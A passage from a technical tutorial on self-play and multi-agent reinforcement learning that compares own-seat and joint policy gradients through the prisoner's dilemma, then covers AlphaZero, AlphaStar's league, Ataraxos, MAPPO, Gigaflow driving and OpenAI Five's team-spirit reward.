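|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | +6 | +6 | +12 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| defects | defects | 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| **Average** | | **2.25** | **−1.5** | **+3.5** | **+2** |

Nearly all the difference between the two updates comes from the row in which the player defects against a cooperator. The own-seat update credits the 5 points to the player's defection and lowers p, while the cross term credits them to the partner's cooperation and raises p by the same amount. With both included, the two cancel, leaving only the episodes in which both players did the same thing. Mutual cooperation earned 3 and mutual defection earned 1, so p rises.

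Now let both learners start at p = 0.5 and move p by 0.1 times their average update, stopping at 0 or 1:

| Step | Own-seat learner: p | Return | Joint learner: p | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 | 0.70 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The own-seat learner follows the slope of its own return, yet that return falls at every step. At the first step, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.35 would raise a player's return from 2.25 to 2.475 if the partner stayed at 0.5, as the own-seat derivative predicts. But the partner uses the same parameters, so its p also drops to 0.35, which lowers the player's return by about 0.55, to 1.93.

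An own-seat update on shared parameters changes every seat's policy, but its derivative includes the effect of changing only one seat's policy. The update can therefore lower the return it is meant to raise. In the wardrobe game, the omitted effect had the same sign as the included one, so leaving it out did no harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the omitted effect has the opposite sign and is more than twice as large, so the update lowers the return.

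### How far the joint learner's success goes

The joint learner scores 3 points only because of these particular payoffs. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a paper on learning to promote cooperation, labels them with the usual letters: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. One of its conditions for a social dilemma is R > (T + S)/2, meaning that mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. The slope of J(p, p) at p = 1 is 2R − (T + S), so full cooperation is a stable end point for the joint learner exactly when this condition holds. If T were 7 instead of 5, the joint learner would stop at p = 5/6 and score about 3.08, slightly more than under full cooperation, because sometimes scoring 7 would more than make up for sometimes scoring 0.

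The condition does not guarantee that the joint learner reaches full cooperation from every starting point. The slope at p = 0 is T + S − 2P, which would be −1 if S were −4 and the other payoffs stayed at 5, 3 and 1. A joint learner that started below p = 1/6 would then follow the local slope down to mutual defection, even though all the conditions for a social dilemma hold and mutual cooperation still gives three times the payoff.

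Full cooperation also earns 3 only when the joint learner plays a copy of itself. Against a defector, the trained joint learner earns 0 and the defector earns 5. Aghajohari and colleagues make a similar objection to sharing rewards in the repeated game, because it produces constant cooperation. They want a policy that gives the opponent a selfish reason to cooperate, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

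Repetition could in principle let the own-seat learner reach cooperation, since a player who remembers the last round can punish defection. As *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) explains, cooperative equilibria then exist, but learners who each maximize their own reward rarely find them. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), policies that remembered one round and were trained by policy gradient in self-play cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperating the better choice whatever the partner did, so the game was no longer a dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) also reports that pairs of selfish gradient learners end in mutual defection, but finds that a population of them can escape it if their learning rates vary. *Learning Robust Social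 Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes language models trained on summed rewards as well as models trained on their own rewards.

### What a seat label changes

So far the network has had no seat label, so both players had to use the same p. With a label, it can learn p for one seat and a different q for the other. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that a label lets a single policy reproduce any collection of separate policies, one per seat. The proof constructs a policy that reads the label and then acts as the separate policy for that seat would. It doesn't show that training will find such a policy, and in a real network an update for one seat usually changes the other seat's behaviour as well.

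In team games, a label can raise the best achievable reward. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies a game equivalent to the earlier one about two workers choosing jobs. The reward is 1 when the players choose differently. If both use the same probability p, their expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5, while players with separate policies can earn 1.

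In the taxi game with labels, the slope for one taxi is 1 − 2q and the slope for the other is 1 − 2p. Both slopes are zero when both taxis toss coins (p = q = 0.5), so something has to break the tie. If chance moves them to p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, the slopes become +0.02 and −0.02, and the gap widens until one taxi always drives to work and the other always drives home. Fu and colleagues rely on noise in the sampled gradients to break the tie in their proof that separate policies can learn the best solution.

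The tie never arises in another example from Emmons and colleagues, where the first taxi's permit covers only the workplace and the second's covers only the residential area. If the first drives to work with probability p and the second with probability q, the reward for both is 1 + p − q. This is the quiz formula plus one, but this is a team game. Without a label, the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel, and the network always earns 1. With a label, p rises to 1, q falls to 0 and both taxis earn 2.

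The need for different roles may be common. Emmons and colleagues generated random symmetric team games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searched for the best shared policy in each. That policy mixed several actions in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. They prove that, outside a class of degenerate games, small changes can always improve on such a mixture if the players may use different policies. But the gain can be tiny. In one of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all take the safe action and 1 + ε if exactly one takes a second action while the other nine take a third, so a label would add only ε.

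The joint gradient in a zero-sum game is still zero after a label is added. In the quiz, raising p changes one player's payoff at a rate of +1 and the other's at a rate of -1, and the same is true of q, so the joint slope is zero for each labelled probability separately. The own-seat derivatives are both +1, so players trained on them still learn to answer correctly.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, adding a label doesn't change where either learner ends up. The own-seat derivatives are −1 − q and −1 − p, both negative, so both players still end up defecting. The slopes of the summed return are 3 − 2q and 3 − 2p, both positive, so the joint learner still cooperates in both seats. If the temptation payoff T is raised from 5 to 7, however, the joint learner can use the label to give the players different roles. One always cooperates and earns 0, the other always defects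 and earns 7, and their average return rises from 3.08 without the label to 3.5 with it.

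## Opponents held fixed: search, snapshots and leagues

The best-known self-play systems learned zero-sum games, where the joint gradient is zero and each player has to learn from its own result. Depending on the system, the designers held fixed the targets the network learns to match, a single stored opponent, or a mixture of many stored opponents during an update.

### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* and called the result AlphaZero.

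Each program uses one network with two outputs. Given a position s, the network assigns a probability pₐ to each move a. It also predicts a value v between −1 and +1, the expected result for the player whose turn it is.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the largest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and U is a bonus:

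U = k · pₐ · √N / (1 + Nₐ).

Here k is a constant, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and Nₐ is the number that chose move a. The bonus favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The search chooses moves for both players this way, using the value to the player whose turn it is. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the search turns the visit counts of the available moves into search probabilities πₐ.

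In a training game, the search chooses every move in both seats. For each position, the program stores the position s, the search probabilities π and the final result z, seen by the player to move. If Black wins, z is +1 in all positions where Black was to move and −1 in all positions where White was. The program then adjusts the network by gradient descent on the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

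The first term pulls the predicted value towards the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The next games use the updated network, so their searches start from better guesses.

Descending the middle term moves θ along Σₐ πₐ ∇log pₐ, a sum of scores weighted by the search probabilities. The average score under the network's own probabilities is zero, so this sum equals

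Σₐ (πₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ.

Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The weights are then −0.3, +0.4 and −0.1, so the second move becomes more likely. The result of the game does not appear in this term, so AlphaZero can learn a good move from a player who went on to lose. REINFORCE with returns of +1 and −1 makes every move the loser played less likely.

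Each seat's result z affects that seat's later moves through the value v, which guides the next search. If z were the sum of both players' results, it would be 0 in every position, so the network would learn to predict 0 and the search would have no basis for preferring winning moves to losing ones. If z were always Black's result, the search would choose moves for White that help Black.

Both π and z depend on θ, because the network guided the searches that produced them, but the program treats them as stored numbers. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient. If derivatives could flow into π, training could lower the loss by making the search's recommendations easier to predict, whether or not they were good.

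AlphaZero's opponent is a live copy of itself. Both seats use the latest parameters, and moves from both become training data. The data lag slightly behind the network. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the last 500,000 games, which is 20 rounds of 25,000 games each.

### The gate in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best network so far, which was not always the newest. Every 1,000 training steps produced a candidate, which played 400 games against the best network and replaced it only by winning more than 55% of them. An equally strong candidate would pass by luck about one time in 50. Until a candidate passed, the old network played both sides of every training game. In training, the learner was updated to match the old network's searches and did not play against it, so the old network served more as a fixed teacher than as a fixed opponent.

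AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's evaluation gate and updated one network continually. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* lists both programs under self-play with the best past agent, which is wrong for AlphaZero.

Neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaZero seems to have needed protection from cycles. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, a leading professional. AlphaZero, which trained without a gate, lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish.

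The gate could not have prevented a cycle anyway, because it compares each candidate only with the current best player. In rock-paper-scissors, paper would pass the gate against rock, scissors against paper, and rock against scissors.

A better explanation is that Go and chess are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that a player in a perfect-information game can choose the move that leads to the best position. With hidden information, a move's value also depends on how often each player would have acted differently, because those frequencies determine what the opponent can infer. For example, if a poker player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon stop calling, so those bets win less.

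### How training against the latest copy can cycle

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of this problem. Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Against a copy of the policy, rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These averages are the own-seat slopes. At equilibrium, the policy plays each action a third of the time.

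Start with slightly too much rock and take steps of 0.1 times the slopes. The last column gives what an opponent could win per round with the best reply:

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 37 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Every policy in this sequence beats the one before it, but after 37 steps the learner favours rock again and is easier to beat than at the start. In the limit of tiny steps it would move in a circle, as in the disc game, but each finite step also moves it slightly outward.

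The average of the policies is much harder to exploit. Against an equal mixture of the policies at steps 0, 12 and 24, no reply wins more than about 0.01 per round. A learner that plays against all its old versions therefore gains little by specializing in the action that beats the newest one.

### Best responses to a fixed mixture

Training against snapshots follows a general scheme. The program keeps a pool of stored policies with parameters φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and gives each a weight wₖ. It then trains a learner to do as well as possible against the mixture:

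maximize Σₖ wₖ J(θ, φₖ).

When the learner stops improving, the program stores a copy of it in the pool, chooses new weights and starts again. Until the pool or the weights change, the learner faces a one-player problem, as it does against a single snapshot.

The weights determine what the process does over many rounds. If all the weight goes to the newest policy and the pool starts with rock, the learner cycles through paper, scissors and rock forever.

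Fictitious play gives equal weight to all previous policies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the resulting mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest policy keeps switching between actions, but each action's share of the history approaches a third. Because the guarantee applies to the mixture, a program that relies on it has to draw one of its stored policies at random for each game or train another network to imitate the average.

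Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the weights by solving a smaller game. The program records how every stored policy does against every other, and the weights are commonly a Nash equilibrium of that table. With only rock in the pool, the best response is paper. With rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so the best response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium puts a third of its weight on each, no response gains anything, and the process ends.

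With neural networks, the best responses are only approximate, and a complex game may have far too many strategies to store. The weights on opponents must then also favour those the learner can still learn from.

### Which opponent to choose

*Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* compared several rules for choosing opponents in three games: a simple soccer game on a grid, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 9-by-9 board, and a sumo match between simulated robots. Depending on the rule, the learner played its latest opponent, the best past one or a random past one.

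The paper's own method trains several pairs of networks at once and matches each learner with the current opponent in the population that does best against it. All the opponents keep learning between updates. This table gives the average win rate of each method's final policies against those of the other methods, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Opponent in training | Soccer | Gomoku | Robot sumo |
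|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 35.7% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Best past | 42.8% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Random past | 20.2% | 40.7% | 49.2% |
| Hardest of 4 | 60.8% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Hardest of 6 (8 in sumo) | 58.5% | 56.0% | 51.4% |

In soccer, policies trained against the hardest of six opponents beat those trained against the latest opponent 71% of the time. In sumo, the method of choosing opponents made little difference, perhaps because every learner started by imitating the same trained robots.

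Random snapshots did worst in soccer and Gomoku, although fictitious play has stronger theoretical support. The paper's explanation is that the learner played many of its games against weak opponents. The test also scored only the final policy, whereas the theory concerns the average over the whole history. Training lasted only 40 to 50 rounds, and using snapshots to prevent cycling helps little if the learner has not had time to cycle.

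The comparison favours the population method in one respect. Each learner got the same number of games, so a population of six, which has six pairs of learners, played more games in total. In sumo, the ordinary methods took about 2.4 hours and the population of eight took almost 21. The paper argues that training eight separate learners by an ordinary method would take about as long, which is a fair response if the goal is to train eight policies but less fair if only one is needed.

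In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the latest-opponent rule circled the equilibrium, while the population method converged. The paper also proves convergence for the population method, but only under assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet.

### Two learning speeds

Cycles can also disappear without stored opponents. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies zero-sum games in which two players have separate parameters. Each player follows its own policy gradient and sees the state and its own rewards, but not the other player's actions. If both learn at the same speed, they may cycle.

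Theorem 1 gives a guarantee if one player learns much more slowly than the other. For an accuracy of ε, the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. Ignoring constants, the slow player's step size is about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's at an accuracy of 0.1.

Let V(x, y) be what the slow player loses on average when it plays x and the fast player plays y. After enough episodes, the slow player's successive policies x₁ to x_N satisfy

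(1/N) Σᵢ max_y V(xᵢ, y) − min_x max_y V(x, y) ≤ ε

on average over the randomness of training. Here max_y V(xᵢ, y) is what policy xᵢ loses to its worst possible opponent, and the term after the minus sign is the smallest such loss that any policy can achieve. A policy drawn at random from the slow player's history is thus nearly as safe as possible. The theorem does not promise this for the slow player's last policy, or for any of the fast player's.

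The difference in speed helps because the fast player has time to find a good reply before the slow player changes much. The slow player then improves against something close to its worst opponent. Training against a snapshot is the extreme case, since the opponent stays fixed until the learner has finished.

The theorem applies to games with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. It does not apply to a single network that plays both seats, because the seats share one set of parameters and one cannot learn 30,000 times faster than the other.

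### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent does. Its strategies form many cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. DeepMind (2019) announced that its program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

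Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league, a population of learners and stored players. All the learners started from networks that had learned to imitate human games. During training, the program regularly saved copies of them with frozen parameters, and by the end it had created almost 900 players. Twelve learners of three kinds trained side by side for 44 days:

| Learner | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
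|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all stored players, 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or sometimes stored ones while the exploiter rarely wins | Whenever the league stores a copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All stored players | 25% of the time when the league stores a copy |

The main agents are the ones that played against people. If the league has no forgotten players or strong exploiters, the 15% of games reserved for them also goes to games between current agents, so up to half of a main agent's opponents may still be learning. The main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, which then play stored copies of these exploiters and learn to resist them. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat, even if they would do poorly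 against a prepared opponent.

Choosing stored players uniformly would waste many games on opponents that the learner always beats. The league therefore selects stored player B for learner A with a probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])^m,

where a larger m concentrates the games on harder opponents. For example, suppose a learner beats three stored players 50%, 80% and 100% of the time. With m = 2 the weights are 0.25, 0.04 and 0, so it plays the hardest opponent in 86% of these games and the easiest in none.

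Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in tests on one map, with both sides playing the same one of the three factions. Training only against current agents gave an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from an equal mix of current and stored opponents. Training only against stored players gave lower ratings. However, agents trained only against current opponents won just 46% of games against the past version of themselves they did worst against, compared with about 70% for the others. They were strong overall but had forgotten how to beat some of their predecessors, as the rock-paper-scissors example would lead us to expect.

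Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These tests support the league's design, although they used a simpler setting than the final training. The matches against people did not test how easily a determined opponent could exploit AlphaStar, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents could not study it over many games.

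In all these games, a learner's reward is its own win or loss, plus some extra rewards and penalties that keep it close to human play. No learner receives credit for an opponent's success, even when a main agent plays its own current copy.

### Strong self-play without a league

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaStar date from 2017 to 2019. Newer systems such as Rho and colleagues' fencing and boxing robots still use stored opponents, but some of the strongest recent systems for games with hidden information train mainly or entirely against a live copy of themselves.

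One is Ataraxos, the program of Sokota and colleagues for Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. The pieces can start in more than 10³³ arrangements. In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. It did not adapt during the three weeks of play, while Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games. The match is therefore a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games, though one person could still miss a weakness in 20 games.

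Ataraxos trains on games played by its current network or a very recent one, and does not average its policies over time. It damps cycles by including a pull towards random play in each update and using several other mechanisms to limit the update's size. The pull and the step size both start large and shrink during training.

A simple version of this pull shows why a weaker pull needs smaller steps. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it subtracts from each slope τ times the policy's deviation from one third. With τ = 0.5 and steps of 0.1, the policy no longer spirals outwards, and after 37 steps its distance from the equilibrium is about a quarter of what it was. With τ = 0.1, steps of 0.1 are too large and the policy still drifts outwards, but steps of 0.05 bring it in again.

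In rock-paper-scissors, the pull toward random play does no harm because random play is the equilibrium. In Stratego, random play is terrible, so the pull has to weaken eventually. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening it too slowly held back the program's play. Weakening it too quickly produced rapid early gains, but the policy then lost its variety, had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit.

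Ataraxos also searches before each move. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions, using its own policy for both sides. It then applies one more damped update to its policy, for the current decision only. Like AlphaZero's search, this assumes that the opponent plays as the program would.

Training took 16 graphics processors one week and cost a few thousand dollars in total. Sokota and colleagues estimate that an earlier attempt at Stratego, which did not reach the level of the best humans, cost about 500 times as much.

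*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used a still simpler method for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program learned by plain policy-gradient self-play, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

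For these matches, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over training, which consistently played better than the latest parameters. Sokota and colleagues found a milder effect, with the average at least as strong as the latest network and less variable between training runs. The average policy has a similar advantage in rock-paper-scissors, but averaging parameters is different from averaging action probabilities, so the explanation may not be the same.

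These results show that superhuman play doesn't require a league in at least some games with hidden information. AlphaStar may still have needed one, since StarCraft is a different game and neither group compared its method with a league.

### What freezing the opponent leaves to the reward

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and set a new record in every version they tried, from two players to five. A method designed for competition can train cooperation in Hanabi because all players receive the same score, so the own-seat and joint gradients point the same way.

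The choice of reward also matters when the opponent in seat 1 is a snapshot. Only the learner's scores remain in the update, but the learner can still receive either its own return or the total for both seats:

E[ R₀ S₀ ] or E[ (R₀ + R₁) S₀ ].

When the learner trains on its own return against a snapshot, its update has no cross terms. The update follows the true gradient of a fixed objective, so small enough steps raise the learner's return on average until the program replaces the snapshot. If the learner trains on the total return instead, the objective is still fixed, but the update also includes E[ R₁ S₀ ], which rewards the learner for raising the snapshot's return.

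In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner that receives only its own return learns to defect against any snapshot, while one that receives the sum of both players' returns learns to cooperate, even with a snapshot that always defects.

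## Parameter sharing and MAPPO

When one live network plays every seat, the programmer still has to choose whether to credit each seat with its own return or with everyone's. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) is a widely used method for training such a network to play as a team. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested it on Hanabi, football scenarios, small StarCraft II battles and simple movement tasks. In most of them it matched or beat more specialized methods. Its update is an own-seat gradient, which optimizes the team's result only because every seat receives the same reward.

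### How MAPPO works

MAPPO trains two networks. The policy network takes one seat's observation and gives a probability for each action. The value network predicts the return from a given point in the game, and this prediction serves as the baseline. If all seats have the same kinds of observations and actions, they share both networks. The value network isn't used to choose actions, so during training it can receive information that the players lack. In Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own, and Yu and colleagues also give the value network the player's own cards.

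Each round of training starts with a batch of episodes in which the current policy plays every seat. The program then compares the value network's prediction before each action with what followed:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward, V(s) is the predicted return from state s, and γ is the discount factor. A positive δₜ means that the step went better than predicted. The advantage of the action adds this surprise to the later ones, with shrinking weights:

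Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the actual return minus V(sₜ). Lower values replace part of the return with predictions, which makes the update less noisy, but errors in the predictions can bias it.

Next, the program changes the policy. For each action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the batch. MAPPO maximizes the average, over all steps and all n seats, of

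min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5. If the action had a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.6 and makes no difference after that. If it had a negative advantage, lowering its probability helps only down to 0.4. A small extra term encourages the policy to keep its choices varied.

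At the start of the update, ρ is 1 and its slope is the score of the action. Leaving aside the extra term, the first step therefore follows

(1/n) Σₖ E[ Aₖ Sₖ ],

where Aₖ Sₖ is shorthand for the sum, over seat k's actions, of advantage times score. This is the own-seat gradient divided by n. In a team game all the advantages come from the same reward, so it is also the gradient of the team's return divided by n.

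The program makes several passes through each batch before collecting a new one. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 passes for difficult tasks and an ε below 0.2. They suspect that larger changes do harm because all seats change at once, so each seat learns from a batch in which its partners behaved differently than they do now. The clip limits each seat's change separately. If ten seats each make their chosen action 20% more likely, the combination of all ten actions becomes about six times as likely (1.2¹⁰).

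### Shared parameters, shared information and shared rewards

Yu and colleagues' version of MAPPO combines a shared policy network, a value network with information about the whole game, and a shared reward. The name depends only on the value network's input. When that network receives only the seat's own observation, they call the method IPPO (independent PPO), even though the seats still share a reward and usually their parameters.

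Seat i's own update is E[ (Rᵢ − b) Sᵢ ], where b is the baseline. Sharing parameters, the case Vadori and colleagues analysed, only sums these terms over the seats. It adds no cross terms, E[ (Rⱼ − b) Sᵢ ] with j ≠ i, which would train a seat to increase the other seats' returns.

A better-informed value network changes only b. Like any baseline that does not depend on seat i's current action, it leaves the average update unchanged. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 makes this concrete. Let both players cooperate with probability 0.5, and suppose the value network even receives the partner's simultaneous choice. It then predicts 4 if the partner cooperates, the average of 3 and 5, and 0.5 if the partner defects. The last two columns multiply the score, +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, by the return and by the advantage:

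| Player | Partner | Return | Prediction | Advantage | Update from return | Update from advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 4 | −1 | +6 | −2 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 4 | +1 | −10 | −2 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **2.25** | **2.25** | **0** | **−1.5** | **−1.5** |

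The extra information about the partner leaves the average update unchanged but reduces its variance from 32.75 to 0.25, so every episode now pushes the player towards defection.

By contrast, sharing the reward makes the average update +2, the same as the joint learner's. This holds with or without a value network, and would also hold with two separate policy networks.

A value network can accidentally bring in other seats' returns. Suppose two seats have different rewards but share a value network whose input doesn't identify the seat. Trained on both seats' returns, the network learns to predict their average. This does no harm when the prediction is used only as a baseline, but with λ below 1 the prediction also replaces part of the return. For example, suppose a driver can either let another car in or hold its place. If it lets the car in, its expected return is 4 and the other car's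 is 10. If it holds its place, both expected returns are 5. To maximize its own return, the driver should hold its place. But with λ = 0 and no immediate reward, the shared network values letting the car in at 7 and holding at 5, so the driver learns to let the car in. Identifying the seat in the value network's input removes this effect, and a λ near 1 keeps it small.

In a team game, the choice of value network can affect only how well the policy learns, because the objective stays the same. Yu and colleagues' results fit this. MAPPO and IPPO scored about the same in two-player Hanabi (23.89 and 24.00 out of 25), but with five players MAPPO scored 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. Their win rates were close on most StarCraft II maps, but on a map with 27 units against 30, the better version of MAPPO won 94% of its battles and IPPO won 70%. Giving the value network the whole state seems to matter more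 as the number of players grows, perhaps because each player's own observation then explains less of the team's result.

Yu and colleagues also had to create a shared reward for their football scenarios, where individual players earn their own rewards for helping to move the ball towards a goal. The program adds these rewards together and gives every player the total, which turns MAPPO's own-seat update into a joint one.

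### One network for drivers with separate goals

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that share parameters but not rewards. In Apple's driving simulator Gigaflow, one network of six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world. The training algorithm is PPO, the clipped method that MAPPO builds on.

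Each road user has its own destination and earns a reward for reaching it, avoiding collisions and staying centred in its lane. It loses reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too sharply. The weights on these terms vary randomly between road users. The network receives only the weights of the road user it is controlling, so it has to cope with the others without knowing in advance which are cautious, which run red lights and which rare few drive against the traffic.

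No driver is rewarded for another's progress. If one driver waits 5 seconds so that ten others save 3 seconds each, its own reward reflects the 5 seconds lost, while a shared reward would reflect a net gain of 25. Even so, the simulated traffic became fairly orderly. Vehicles learned to take turns at merges, get through crowded roundabouts and sometimes untangle gridlock. In a test where a blockage forced several motorway lanes into one, all vehicles got through reliably after about 100 billion steps of experience. Individual rewards can produce this much coordination because a crash lowers both drivers' rewards, so each has a reason to avoid it. We cannot tell from this result whether drivers with a shared reward would have been more considerate.

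A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Without further training, the network beat the best specialized programs on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax driving benchmarks. It had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all of them to faults in the data or to other road users. It had 187 collisions in Waymax's 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that five were avoidable and the network's fault. These are the developers' own judgments, but they published videos of the incidents.

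The most striking figure is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. In that test, the same network drove all the vehicles, with reward weights that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. The figure therefore applies to traffic made up of careful copies of one driver, and is little evidence of how safely that driver would perform among different ones.

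*CaRL* (2025) trained a driving program without self-play and scored 93.1 on nuPlan, close to Gigaflow's 93.8, so Gigaflow's score does not show that self-play is needed to reach this level. CaRL used a thousandth of the training data and a similar amount of computing. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to follow Gigaflow's approach with a public simulator but did not reach its performance. It made major changes to the training process, so it was not an exact replication. It did confirm that varying the reward weights produces the intended variety of driving styles.

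### Team spirit

A programmer can also choose a reward between these two extremes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) does this with a setting called team spirit. The paper describes OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. One network controls all five heroes of a team, and its input includes which hero it is controlling.

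Winning the game pays a reward to every hero on the team. Many smaller rewards go to a single hero, for instance for collecting gold, and a hero that dies loses 1 point. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, team spirit t changes the hero's reward to

rᵢ = (1 − t)ρᵢ + tρ̄.

At t = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at t = 1 all five receive the average. A hero's own reward has a weight of 1 − 0.8t, because it also counts toward the average, and each teammate's reward has a weight of 0.2t. If the reward for dying is −1, then at t = 0.3 a death gives the hero that dies −0.76 and each teammate −0.06. At t = 1 it gives all five −0.2.

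Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to play for the team, so they aimed for t = 1. They started at 0.3 because a hero that receives everyone's rewards learns from a noisier signal. If a teammate wins a fight on the other side of the map, a fully shared reward also reinforces whatever the hero happened to be doing. A low t early in training reduces this noise and helps each hero learn to fight and move competently. Unlike a baseline, it also changes the objective, making it somewhat selfish.

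The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much it can change. With two players, a player's own return has the weight 1 − t/2 and the partner's return has the weight t/2. If the partner cooperates with probability q, raising one's own p changes one's own return at the rate −1 − q and the partner's at the rate 4 − q. The own-seat slope for the mixed reward is therefore

(1 − t/2)(−1 − q) + (t/2)(4 − q) = −1 − q + 2.5t.

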